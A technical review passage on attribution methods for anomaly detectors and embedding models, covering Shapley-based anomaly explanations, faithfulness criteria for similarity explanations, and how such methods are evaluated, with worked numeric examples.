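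It is also possible to score each combination of a pixel and a frequency. With $\Delta = x - u_j$, pixel $i$ contributes $\Delta_i v_{ki}\,(v_k^{\top}\Delta)$ to the squared distance at frequency $k$. For a difference of $(3,1)$, this gives:

| | Low frequency | High frequency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The sums are the ordinary pixel and frequency scores. Individual entries can be negative, as for pixel 2 here, even though every squared difference is positive. With this technique, Kauffmann and colleagues found that a detector for industrial defects relied partly on high frequencies in irrelevant parts of the image.

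Embeddings can be rotated freely. This makes the contributions of their coordinates arbitrary, but it also lets a virtual layer use a rotation whose coordinates people can interpret.

### Why reconstruction errors can mislead

An autoencoder that has only seen normal data should rebuild anomalies badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score:

$$e(x) = \sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 ,$$

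where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input. This is already a sum over features, and it is tempting to read each term as that feature's contribution. But the rebuilt value of one feature depends on all the others.

Suppose each normal input consists of three equal values, such as readings from three identical sensors, and the autoencoder reconstructs any input by replacing each value with the average of the three. If the first sensor fails and $(1,1,1)$ becomes $(4,1,1)$, the reconstruction is $(2,2,2)$. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, so a third of the total falls on the two working sensors.

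In this example, the faulty sensor still has the largest error, but that isn't guaranteed. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested how often this happens with principal component analysis (PCA), which is in effect a linear autoencoder. He took data on 87 cars with 11 features each, such as price, weight and engine size, and replaced one value at a time with the highest value of that feature in the data. The altered feature had the largest reconstruction error in only 31.6% of 957 trials, and in 27.1% when he used the lowest value instead. Both rates are higher than the 9% expected from guessing.

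Takeishi instead computes Shapley values of the total error. When only some features are known, he averages the error over the plausible values of the missing ones, given the known ones. The model behind PCA lets him calculate this average exactly. With this method, the altered feature ranked first in 48.4% of trials in both tests. It was among the top three in 80.1% of trials in one test and 71.0% in the other, compared with 60.5% and 47.1% for the raw errors. This is a clear improvement, but the top-ranked feature was still wrong in more than half of the trials.

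### What should replace a missing feature?

Shapley values require a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, and for anomaly scores this decision can determine the answer. For the sensor reading $(4,1,1)$, different choices divide the same error of 6 as follows:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of each feature | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, reference $(0,0,0)$ | 8 | −1 | −1 |
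| Shapley values, reference $(1,1,1)$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, reference $(4,4,4)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values, missing values chosen to minimise the error | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All three reference inputs are perfectly normal, but each gives a different explanation. The first sensor accounts for the entire anomaly score when the reference is $(1,1,1)$ and for none of it when the reference is $(4,4,4)$.

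The last row uses a method by Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*. They object to fixed references because a good replacement depends on both the input and the features that remain. Their method keeps the features in $S$ and looks near the input for values of the others that make the anomaly score as low as possible:

$$v(S) = \min_{y\,:\,y_S = x_S} e(y).$$

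In the table, the readings outside $S$ can take any values, however far from the input. A single reading is never anomalous by itself, since the other two could match it, so $v(S)$ is 0 for any one feature. It is also 0 for the second and third together, because their readings are equal. Readings of 4 and 1 cannot both be normal, and the error is smallest when the third reading is 2.5, which gives 4.5. Averaging each reading's contribution over all orders gives 3.5, 1.25 and 1.25. Takeishi's earlier method would divide the error in the same proportions if its model assumed almost no noise.

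This gives the faulty sensor a smaller share than the raw errors do, because the anomaly score only reflects a disagreement between the first reading and the other two, and either side could be wrong. The true values could be $(1,1,1)$, with one faulty sensor, or $(4,4,4)$, with two. One fault is more likely than two if faults are rare and independent, but the score doesn't include that information about the sensors. Takeishi and Kawahara say that locating a fault rigorously requires a physical or causal model of the system, and that attribution can only provide clues.

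Solving a separate minimisation for every subset would take too long. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore solve one with no features fixed and one for each feature with only that feature fixed, then average these solutions to get the replacements for larger subsets. A penalty keeps the solutions close to the input. Takeishi and Kawahara consider this fast enough for data with 100 to 500 features. The method works for any detector whose score has a usable gradient, including autoencoders.

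### Explaining the reconstruction instead of the error

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from the features with the largest errors and explains why the autoencoder rebuilt each of them as it did. It uses kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression and fills in missing features from a background set of examples. A feature contributes to the anomaly if it moves the rebuilt value away from the real one, and offsets the anomaly if it brings the two closer.

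In the sensor example, the first reading is 4 and its rebuilt value is 2. If the background average is 2 for every sensor, the second and third readings each lower the rebuilt value by a third, so both contribute to the anomaly. For a user, this means the first reading is suspicious because the other two are low. A ranking by error does not show this broken relationship between the features.

Antwarg and colleagues illustrate this with a prescription for an unusually large amount of painkillers. The autoencoder predicts a smaller amount because the patient is young, has no other illnesses and recently had another prescription, while a recent car accident makes the large amount less anomalous. They had also tried explaining the total error with kernel SHAP, but the top features were mostly those with the largest errors anyway.

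In one of several tests, a car manufacturer's experts used the method to examine 114 suspicious warranty claims. The four who gave interviews found that it showed them where to start. The test did not compare the method with another explanation, so we cannot tell how much the particular method mattered.

In a second test, the team built autoencoders around known relationships, such as $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$, and altered $x_5$ or its counterpart in another sum. The method identified the right group of features for all but seven of 5,000 anomalies, and a larger background set eliminated those seven errors. But when $x_5$ was altered, the right answer was the whole group $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$, so the test shows that the method finds related features but doesn't show whether it can pick out the altered one.

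Finally, they replaced the features in an explanation with average values to see whether the anomaly score fell. For credit card transactions, it fell from 0.0252 to 0.0173, only slightly lower than the 0.0181 they got by replacing a random set of features. For network connections, the score rose slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0006. It fell to 0.0003 only when they used the autoencoder's reconstructions as replacements. An average value may be abnormal in combination with the remaining features, which is why Takeishi and Kawahara adapted the reference to each input.

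### When a measurement does not match its prediction

Some monitoring systems predict one quantity from others, such as a building's energy use from the weather and the time of day, and raise an alarm when the measured value $y$ is far from the prediction $f(x)$. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input) cannot explain the deviation $f(x) - y$. Subtracting $y$ shifts the function by a constant, which doesn't affect these methods, so they give the same attributions for the deviation as for the prediction alone.

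For example, the function $3x_1 + 2x_2$ from the first section predicts 7 for the input $(1,2)$. With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 3 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$ whether the measured value is 5, 7 or 9, so the attributions explain the prediction but not the anomaly.

The proof covers only the plain difference. The squared deviation does change with $y$, but comparing it with its value at the reference input can give misleading scores. If the measured value is 9, the squared deviation is 4 at the input and 81 at the reference of zeros, so the scores would add up to −77, as if the features had made the measurement less anomalous.

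Likelihood compensation, from Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, avoids a fixed reference. It looks for the smallest correction $\delta$ to the input that would make the prediction fit the measurement:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{\big(y - f(x+\delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \nu\sum_i |\delta_i| .$$

$\sigma^2$ is the typical squared error of the model near $x$, and the two penalties keep the correction small and limit it to a few features. When the measured value in the example is 9, a very small $\lambda$ and no second penalty give corrections of 0.46 to the first feature and 0.31 to the second. If the measured value is 5, the signs reverse. If only the second penalty is used, and it is small, the whole correction for a value of 9 is made to the first feature, at 0.67, because that feature has the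 stronger effect on the prediction. The choice of penalty therefore affects which features appear responsible.

These corrections are in the units of the features and do not add up to the anomaly score, so they are closer to a counterfactual than to an attribution with completeness. The method needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients or training data. However, it applies to models that predict a separate measured quantity, and does not directly replace the autoencoder methods above.

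On Boston house-price data with 13 features, likelihood compensation mostly highlighted the same features as Shapley values and LIME for the two most anomalous districts. It took a few seconds per district, while exact Shapley values took about an hour. The signs of its scores were also easier to interpret, because a positive score means that a higher value of the feature would fit the price better.

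Idé and colleagues also applied the method to a month of hourly energy data from an office building in India. The anomaly score was unusually high around Thursday, 19 October, and the corrections pointed to the time of day and to the variables for Saturday and Sunday. Energy use that day had looked like a weekend's. LIME and a simple check for unusual input values showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern. The 19th was a national holiday missing from the model's calendar, so the fault was probably in the model rather than the building.

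## What would it mean for an explanation of an embedding to be faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and that a list of feature scores doesn't make one by itself. The scores could be meant to predict what happens when a feature changes, to rank the features, or to pick out the few that matter most. For a classifier, the claim at least concerns the score of the predicted class, whereas for an embedding someone must also choose which quantity to explain. Faithfulness therefore has to be judged against a chosen quantity, and an explanation can be right about one quantity and wrong about another.

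### Four quantities that disagree

Suppose an encoder copies a positive feature $x_1$ into both coordinates, $\phi(x) = (x_1, x_1)$, and ignores all other features. An attribution of the embedding's similarity to itself therefore gives $x_1$ all the credit. But every embedding points in the same direction, so any two inputs have a cosine similarity of 1, whatever their values of $x_1$. The attribution is correct for a search engine that ranks by dot product but useless for one that ranks by cosine similarity.

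The disagreement can also be less extreme. The encoder $\phi(x) = (x_1 + x_3,\; x_2)$ maps the input $(1,2,4)$ to $(5,2)$. With a reference of zeros, four reasonable choices of quantity give these scores:

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity (total 29) | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Latent shift when the feature is masked | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dot product with an input whose embedding is $(0,1)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
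| A later decision: first coordinate minus twice the second | 1 | −4 | 4 |

The latent shift is the distance the embedding moves when the input is altered. Crabbé and van der Schaar use it to test their label-free scores, although those scores divide up the self-similarity. Here the two quantities rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite orders, so the test would penalise an exactly correct attribution of self-similarity.

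This particular conflict disappears if all embeddings have length 1. The squared distance between two such embeddings is $2 - 2\cos(x,x')$ (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*), so latent shift and cosine similarity always agree on which change is larger. According to *Semantics at an Angle* (2025), OpenAI's and Google's text embedding models returned vectors of length 1 in April 2025, but many other providers' models did not.

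### When length gets the credit

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. These networks output a vector, and a final step discards its length. Attribution methods usually explain the vector before this step, so they can credit inputs that affect only the length. In one set of artificial images, half of each image determined the direction and the other half determined only the length. A standard method placed 72% of its scores on the half that could not affect the prediction.

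Cosine similarity discards length too, so the same argument should apply to embeddings, although Bin Zaqy and Bent do not test any. Their example function shows how badly it can go wrong:

$$\phi(a,b) = e^{b}(\sin a, \cos a).$$

Feature $a$ sets the embedding's direction and feature $b$ sets its length. At $a = \pi/2$ and $b = 1$, gradient times input on the self-similarity gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of about 7.39. Cosine similarity to any other input depends on $a$ but not on $b$, so for someone using cosine similarity, the explanation credits the wrong feature.

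Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that any single smooth number computed from an output vector has blind points, where it does not respond to small changes in the vector's direction. For the dot product with a fixed vector, these are the points where the output lies along that vector or directly opposite it. Self-similarity compares an embedding with a frozen copy of itself, so it always starts at a blind point. Small changes there register only through the embedding's length, which cosine similarity ignores, so simple gradient methods fail on the cosine similarity of an input with itself.

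Methods that use larger changes are less affected. With a reference of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assigns scores of 4.03 to $a$ and 3.36 to $b$. These scores are correct for the dot product, but one of them still goes to a feature that has no influence on cosine similarity.

### Completeness

Scores meant to show how much each feature contributed to a total must add up to that total, a property called completeness. A method that only ranks features doesn't need completeness, because it doesn't divide up a total.

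One objection to completeness is that it rules out very little. The label-free scores for the toy encoder in the first section were 4 and 6, but 6 and 4 or 10 and 0 would also satisfy completeness, because they have the same sum. Defenders of Shapley values can reply that adding three more rules, such as giving nothing to a feature that has no effect, leaves only one possible division.

Even that division can mislead. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan application. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists the two main reasons gives missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit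 use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

Joint effects like this are normal in similarity scores. In the earlier example with two matching pairs, every patch and word has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing any one of them lowers the similarity by 1. Here the Shapley values divide the credit fairly but understate the effect of removing a patch or word.

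A stricter standard would require the explanation to contain enough information to rebuild the whole embedding. Researchers at Anthropic use this standard for *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a language model's internal vectors in English. One model writes the description and another tries to reconstruct the vector from it, and training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a vector without being true of it. Suppose a vector is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as being the language model's decision to soften bad news. If the second model needs only the part about words to reconstruct the vector, the part about the decision could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

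The Anthropic researchers' own measurements give this some support. They removed single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims harmed it most, but removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones. This suggests that the reconstruction rewards closeness to the right vector rather than truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. However, the researchers tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

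### Rotating and rescaling the embedding

Rotating all embeddings leaves every similarity unchanged, so an explanation of similarity should not change either. One objection is that some axes seem to have meanings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, use independent component analysis, a method for finding axes along which the data vary independently. They interpret cosine similarity as a sum of the meanings that two texts share along each axis.

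This is compatible with rotation invariance, because the analysis finds its axes from the embeddings themselves. Rotating all the embeddings first should yield the same axes, perhaps in a different order or with opposite signs, but neither difference affects the products being added up. Invariance only rules out explanations that depend on the particular axes the encoder outputs.

A better objection is that some systems use the coordinates directly. Software that shortens Gemini embeddings does this, and a faithful explanation of its output has to change when a rotation changes the output. Rotation invariance follows from choosing to explain similarity, and it doesn't apply to every use of an embedding.

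The choice matters even more for rescaling. If the toy encoder's first coordinate becomes ten times larger, dividing the linear classifier's corresponding weight by ten keeps the class score from the first section at 7 and the feature contributions at 3 and 4. The self-similarity scores, however, change from 4 and 6 to 103 and 6. An explanation of the classifier should therefore be unaffected by the rescaling, but an explanation of similarity has to reflect it.

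*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that training sometimes leaves the scale of each coordinate undetermined. The paper studies linear recommender models, which learn embeddings of users and items so that their dot product predicts what a user will choose. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of every user embedding by some number and dividing the same coordinate of every item embedding by the same number changes the cosine similarities between items but not the predictions or the loss.

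Suppose a recommendation model gives two items the embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item embedding by 10 raises the similarity to 0.98, and dividing it by 10 lowers the similarity to −0.98. The model's recommendations are identical in all three cases, as long as the first coordinate of every user embedding is scaled by the inverse factor. For embeddings with as many coordinates as there are items, Steck and colleagues find a scaling that also leaves the recommendations unchanged but gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

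A second objective penalises large user and item embeddings separately, which fixes the scale and makes the similarities unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these similarities are the most meaningful ones. They derive these results for linear models and only expect deep networks to have similar problems.

Bouhsine replies that the fault is in using a similarity measure that the model was not trained for. If training compares vectors of length 1, as contrastive training with cosine similarity does, rescaling a coordinate generally changes the loss, so the scale is not arbitrary. Normalising the vectors only after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. This reply is convincing for contrastive encoders, though one of its illustrations is wrong. Bouhsine stretches two item vectors in the same way and says that their dot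 product stays the same, which is generally false. Steck and colleagues themselves list training with cosine similarity as a remedy.

For the recommender model, an attribution could divide the item similarity of 0.98 perfectly among the features without showing anything about what the model learned from its data. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it describes the fixed model it was computed from, and calls a dependence training-supported if training constrained it. An explanation of the item similarity would be faithful, but the dependence it described would not be training-supported.

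### Should equivalent networks have the same explanation?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, requires implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must also get the same attributions. Gradient-based methods satisfy this because equal functions have equal gradients. LRP can violate it, even in a very small network.

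For inputs that are zero or positive, consider one network that outputs $x_1$ and another that computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, then outputs $h_1 - h_2$. Both compute the same function, and $x_2$ never affects the result. For the input $(3,2)$, both output 3, but LRP explains them differently:

| Network and LRP setting | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First network, any $\gamma$ | 3 | 0 |
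| Second network, $\gamma = 0$ | 3 | 0 |
| Second network, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Second network, very large $\gamma$ | 1.8 | 1.2 |

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a larger version of this. It inserts a layer whose extra contributions cancel out, so the classifier's output is unchanged. An LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions then assigns nearly all the relevance to parts of the image not connected to the output.

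Crabbé and van der Schaar list the lack of implementation invariance as a limitation of LRP-based explanations of similarities and clusters. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) requires implementation invariance for pairs of features too, and criticises a method that finds interactions by inspecting only a network's first layer. Integrated Jacobians meet this requirement because they use only the encoder's gradients. The two equivalent networks for kernel k-means raise the same issue, because LRP can trace features properly in only one of them.

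LRP's defenders can answer that faithfulness to what a model computes should include how it computes it. In the second network above, $x_2$ enters both neurons before it cancels out. Šekrst and Geld point out that a test of behaviour cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output, so an implementation-invariant attribution can't show which one a model uses. A more practical argument is that LRP uses a positive $\gamma$ to suppress the noise in the gradients of deep networks. With $\gamma = 0$, LRP on a ReLU network without biases is the same as gradient times input, so it is implementation-invariant but just as noisy.

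Using the network's structure does not guarantee a good description of it. A faithful report on the second network would show that $x_2$ contributed 2 through one neuron and −2 through the other. The score of 1.2 shows neither these contributions nor that $x_2$ has no effect. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested many propagation methods, including versions of LRP, and found that all but one produced explanations that did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. This would be especially damaging for an embedding, because two encoders could share their early layers and produce completely different similarities.

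If an explanation is meant to show which inputs affect a similarity score, implementation invariance seems the right requirement, and an attribution of 1.2 to an input that has no effect is an error. An explanation of the mechanism can differ between networks, but it needs its own test, such as switching off the neurons that LRP marks as relevant.

### Predicting interventions

Masking, seemingly the most direct test of a claim about inputs, replaces features with other values, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. When most of a photograph's patches are greyed out, the change in its embedding may show how the encoder responds to grey patches rather than what the missing patches contributed. The setting $p$ in FIxLIP lets users stay closer to complete inputs, but it does not ensure that the masked inputs resemble the training data.

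Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a definition of faithfulness that addresses this with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the interventions to be ones that the model was trained on or explicitly regularised for. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so replacing a word with the mask token is an intervention it was trained on.

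The agreement condition is useful for similarity scores because it requires us to say which input we intend to change. In the toy example with a dot product of 15, the first feature of $x$ has a score of 7 and the first feature of $x'$ has a score of 12. Each score equals the fall in similarity when we mask that feature alone. The two scores add up to 19, which is more than the whole similarity, but masking both features lowers it by only 13, the sum of the three pair scores involved (6, 1 and 6). First-order scores are therefore faithful to changes in one input, but changes in both require pair scores.

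Scores for cosine similarity can fail the condition even with one input. In the Distance Explainer example, the second feature of $x$ has a positive gradient-based score, but masking that feature raises the similarity.

Validity is harder to satisfy for existing encoders. Hiding patches is a fair intervention if the encoder was trained on images with randomly hidden patches, but an encoder trained only on whole photographs would have to extrapolate. Training on masked inputs could make masking valid but less informative. Contrastive training often pulls the embeddings of altered copies towards that of the original, so an encoder trained this way on masked copies would learn to give them nearly the same embedding.

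There is also a case against making validity part of the definition. If someone uploads a half-blank scan to a search engine, the encoder still computes a response, and an explanation can describe that response correctly. In the terms of *Representable but Unlearned*, the definition combines faithfulness to the fixed model with support from training. It seems clearer to keep the two separate, because a masking result can be accurate about the encoder and still be poor evidence of what the encoder does with ordinary inputs.

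### Why criteria rank the same explanations differently

Even after someone has chosen a quantity, different measures of faithfulness can prefer different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a model that has four features and outputs a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on three common criteria:

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
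|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity measures how badly an explanation's scores predict the effect of removing each feature. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the two top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed. Each explanation does best on one criterion. The third explanation ranks the last two features highest because removing both takes away 19 of the model's 20 points, although removing either one alone hardly changes the score.

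Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: what the explanation claims, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results. None of the criteria is a bad measure. The paper concludes that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so they have to depend on the explanation's purpose. For a loan refusal, it argues that the explanation should compare the applicant with one who only just qualified, because the refusal notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short.

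Their argument covers models that make predictions, but most of it applies to embeddings too. All eight criteria require only a numeric output, such as a similarity score. The argument about references also applies to search, where the earlier example used the second-best result as the background.

Under the criteria, a higher number means more support for the output being explained. That suits the question of why two texts are alike, but not the question of what determines their similarity, where a word that makes the texts less similar matters as much as one that makes them more similar. Latent shift has no such direction, because any change to the input can only move the embedding away from its original position. The criteria also involve altering a single input, whereas a similarity score has two. Masking words in the query, in the document or in both tests a different claim in each case,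 so evaluators have to specify which claim the explanation is meant to support.

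## How well do the methods perform when tested?

The correct explanation of a trained encoder's output is usually unknown, so developers test attribution methods indirectly. They train networks whose correct explanations they know, hide the features that a method ranks highest, add noise to the input or the weights, or compare the scores with human annotations. These tests check different claims, and a method can come first in one and do badly in another. Most of the comparisons below come from the developers of one of the competing methods.

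### Networks with a known answer

To test BiLRP, their version of relevance propagation for pairs of features, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matching digits in two random six-digit sequences, then trained a neural network to reproduce its output. The network receives each digit as a code of ten numbers, and the codes for different digits partly resemble each other, which makes the task harder. It has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, followed by an embedding with 50 coordinates. After 10,000 training steps, its error was about 0.001, so it reproduced the counts almost perfectly.

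The correct explanation is a six-by-six table showing which digits match. For each method, the team combined the scores for each pair of digits and compared the result with the correct table using cosine similarity. BiLRP came closest. Hessian times product, which is BiLRP with $\gamma = 0$, also found the matches but gave negative scores to some pairs that should have had none. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.09 removed most of these. One of the weakest baselines only multiplied and squared the input values. It could not tell matching digits from others because it did not use the network.

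Suppose four pairs of digits have correct scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Scores of 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the correct ones, while scores of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.6 reach 0.99. The measure therefore penalises spurious negative scores more than an uneven split between the true matches. Multiplying every score by a hundred would not change the result.

Results from a network this small may not hold for larger ones. Gradients become noisier with depth, so the best $\gamma$ for two hidden layers may be wrong for an encoder with dozens of layers. The team could also see how each value of $\gamma$ affected agreement with the correct answer, which is impossible for an ordinary encoder. The test assumes implementation invariance between the program and the network, which relevance propagation does not guarantee when $\gamma$ is positive. The two main methods ranked in the same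 order in the larger BERT encoder that Vasileiou and Eberle trained to count matching nouns, but that task is far simpler than judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

Methods that estimate a precisely defined quantity can also be tested against exact values. With up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues could run a model on every possible mask and calculate the exact Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. They measured an estimator's error as the sum of its squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. On benchmarks that included tables, images, text and graphs, their method ProxySHAP was more accurate than earlier estimators, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models were ensembles of decision trees, which may favour ProxySHAP because it imitates the model with trees, but it was also more accurate on other kinds of model. This is good evidence that ProxySHAP estimates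 interactions accurately, but it doesn't show whether those interactions are a good explanation. For CLIP, with 60 to 72 tokens to explain, there were no exact values, so the team had to rely on tests that hide features.

### Hiding the highest-scoring features

If a method has found the features that matter, hiding them should change the output more than hiding others. For a single embedding, Crabbé and van der Schaar measure the latent shift:

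$$\big\lVert \phi(x) - \phi\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \bar{x}\big)\big\rVert .$$

The mask $m$ is 0 for the highest-scoring features, which take their values from the reference input $\bar{x}$, and 1 for the rest. In the toy encoder with a reference of zeros, masking the first feature of $(1,2)$ moves the embedding by 1.41 and masking the second moves it by 2. Their label-free scores, 4 and 6, rank the features in the same order.

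The test covered three encoders: one trained to remove noise from handwritten digits, one trained to reconstruct heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR on small photographs. For each encoder, the shift rose steeply as the first few features disappeared and then more slowly. Every attribution tool did better than a random order, and integrated gradients did best on all three encoders. Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a reference input, which could explain part of its lead if the test inserts the same reference. The scores also divide up self-similarity rather than latent shift, and the previous section showed that the two can rank features differently.

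Crabbé and van der Schaar used class labels to check scores that rank training examples. They took 1,000 training examples and counted how many of the top-ranked ones shared the class of the new input. Agreement is more informative here because the encoders had not seen the labels. But the check works only if the encoder places members of a class close together. For example, if an encoder grouped photographs by background colour, an accurate method would score badly.

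Hamilton and colleagues tested explanations of image search on pairs of photographs that contained the same kind of object. For first-order methods, they blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest scores and measured the change in similarity. For second-order methods, they selected an object in the query image, used the explanation to find its counterpart in the other image, and hid everything except these two regions. A method did better when the encoder gave the two remaining regions a higher similarity.

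They also measured how far each method's scores were from satisfying completeness, and how well the counterpart it found overlapped with a human outline of the object. The table shows the results for MoCo v2, an encoder trained without labels:

| Method | First-order score | Second-order score | Completeness error, first-order | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
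| LIME | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients on the feature map | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| SBSM | 0.22 | 0.69 | – | 0.57 |
| Search activation map | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| GradCAM | 0.19 | – | 0.46 | – |

SBSM is an early masking method for image search. Kernel SHAP and LIME, which also use masked images, did better than the methods that work on the network's feature map. The methods ranked similarly on three other encoders, although a version of SHAP that hides nested squares equalled or beat Kernel SHAP on all four encoders. These masking methods have an advantage in the first-order test because their scores are chosen to predict what happens when parts of the image are hidden.

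The methods score similarly in the second-order test. On another encoder, ResNet-50, they all scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Without the score for a randomly chosen region, it is hard to judge whether 0.74 is good. The test may also be too easy for a method that always finds the matching object, even if that object doesn't explain the original similarity. For example, two isolated dogs are likely to look similar to the encoder even if the original photographs were similar because of their grassy backgrounds.

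Completeness errors are easier to interpret. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, but GradCAM's error was 12.8 on one encoder and 14.9 on another, so the size of its scores has no clear meaning there. Kernel SHAP's error of zero is less informative, because the method forces its scores to add up to the similarity.

Moeller and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on CLIP, changing either the image or the caption and leaving the other intact. They removed image patches in order of their attribution scores, plotted the similarity, and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means the similarity fell faster. For OpenAI's CLIP, the area was 16.3 for their method, integrated Jacobians, and 20.5 for a random order. The four alternatives scored between 20.3 and 24.0. Three of them were worse than random and the fourth was barely better. When the researchers added patches instead,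 where a larger area is better, integrated Jacobians scored 24.4 and a random order scored 20.5.

These results show that integrated Jacobians finds relevant patches, but outperforming methods that do no better than chance is a weak test. The team also had to reconstruct one of the competing methods, InteractionLIME, because the original code was unavailable. InteractionLIME did much better on captions. In a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO, it slightly outperformed integrated Jacobians both for deleting words (4.05 against 4.32, lower is better) and for inserting them (9.89 against 9.26, higher is better).

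When a map has both positive and negative scores, deleting pixels should change the similarity in the direction that matches their scores. Meijer and Bos tested Distance Explainer on a photograph of a bee compared with one of a fly. Deleting the pixels that the map marked as least fly-like brought the images' embeddings much closer together, as it should. Deleting the most fly-like pixels should have pushed them apart, but it had about as little effect as deleting random pixels. Meijer and Bos explain that the model had already identified the bee with high confidence, so there was little fly-likeness to remove. This is plausible, but the test still supports only one half of the map, and for one pair of images.

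All these tests may partly measure how the model responds to the masking itself. Meijer and Bos acknowledge this and suggest replacing plain colour with blurred or generated content.

### Three tests for images and captions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, which introduced FIxLIP, proposes tests that treat image patches and caption tokens together. As before, $v(M)$ is the true similarity when only the tokens in $M$ are visible, and $\hat{v}(M)$ is the similarity predicted by adding up an explanation's scores for those tokens and their pairs.

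The first test, *p-faithfulness correlation*, draws random masks in which each token is visible with probability $p$ and computes the rank correlation between $v(M)$ and $\hat{v}(M)$. Using ranks makes it possible to compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

The second is the *area between the insertion and deletion curves*. For every number of tokens $k$, the software looks for the set $M_k^{\max}$ that the explanation predicts to have the highest similarity and the set $M_k^{\min}$ that it predicts to have the lowest. The result is the sum of the true differences:

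$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ v\big(M_k^{\max}\big) - v\big(M_k^{\min}\big)\Big].$$

A random ranking scores 0 on average. For a first-order explanation, the best set of size $k$ is the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. With pair scores, the best set of three tokens may not contain the best set of two, so the software searches for good sets step by step and may miss the best one.

The third test, *pointing game recognition*, uses four ImageNet photographs arranged in a single image and a caption that names one to four of the objects. Positive scores should connect a word to its own photograph, and negative scores should connect it to the others. With $A$ for the sum of absolute scores of each kind, the result is

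$$\frac{\sum_k \big(A^{+}_{\text{in},k} + A^{-}_{\text{out},k}\big)}{\sum_k \big(A_{\text{in},k} + A_{\text{out},k}\big)},$$

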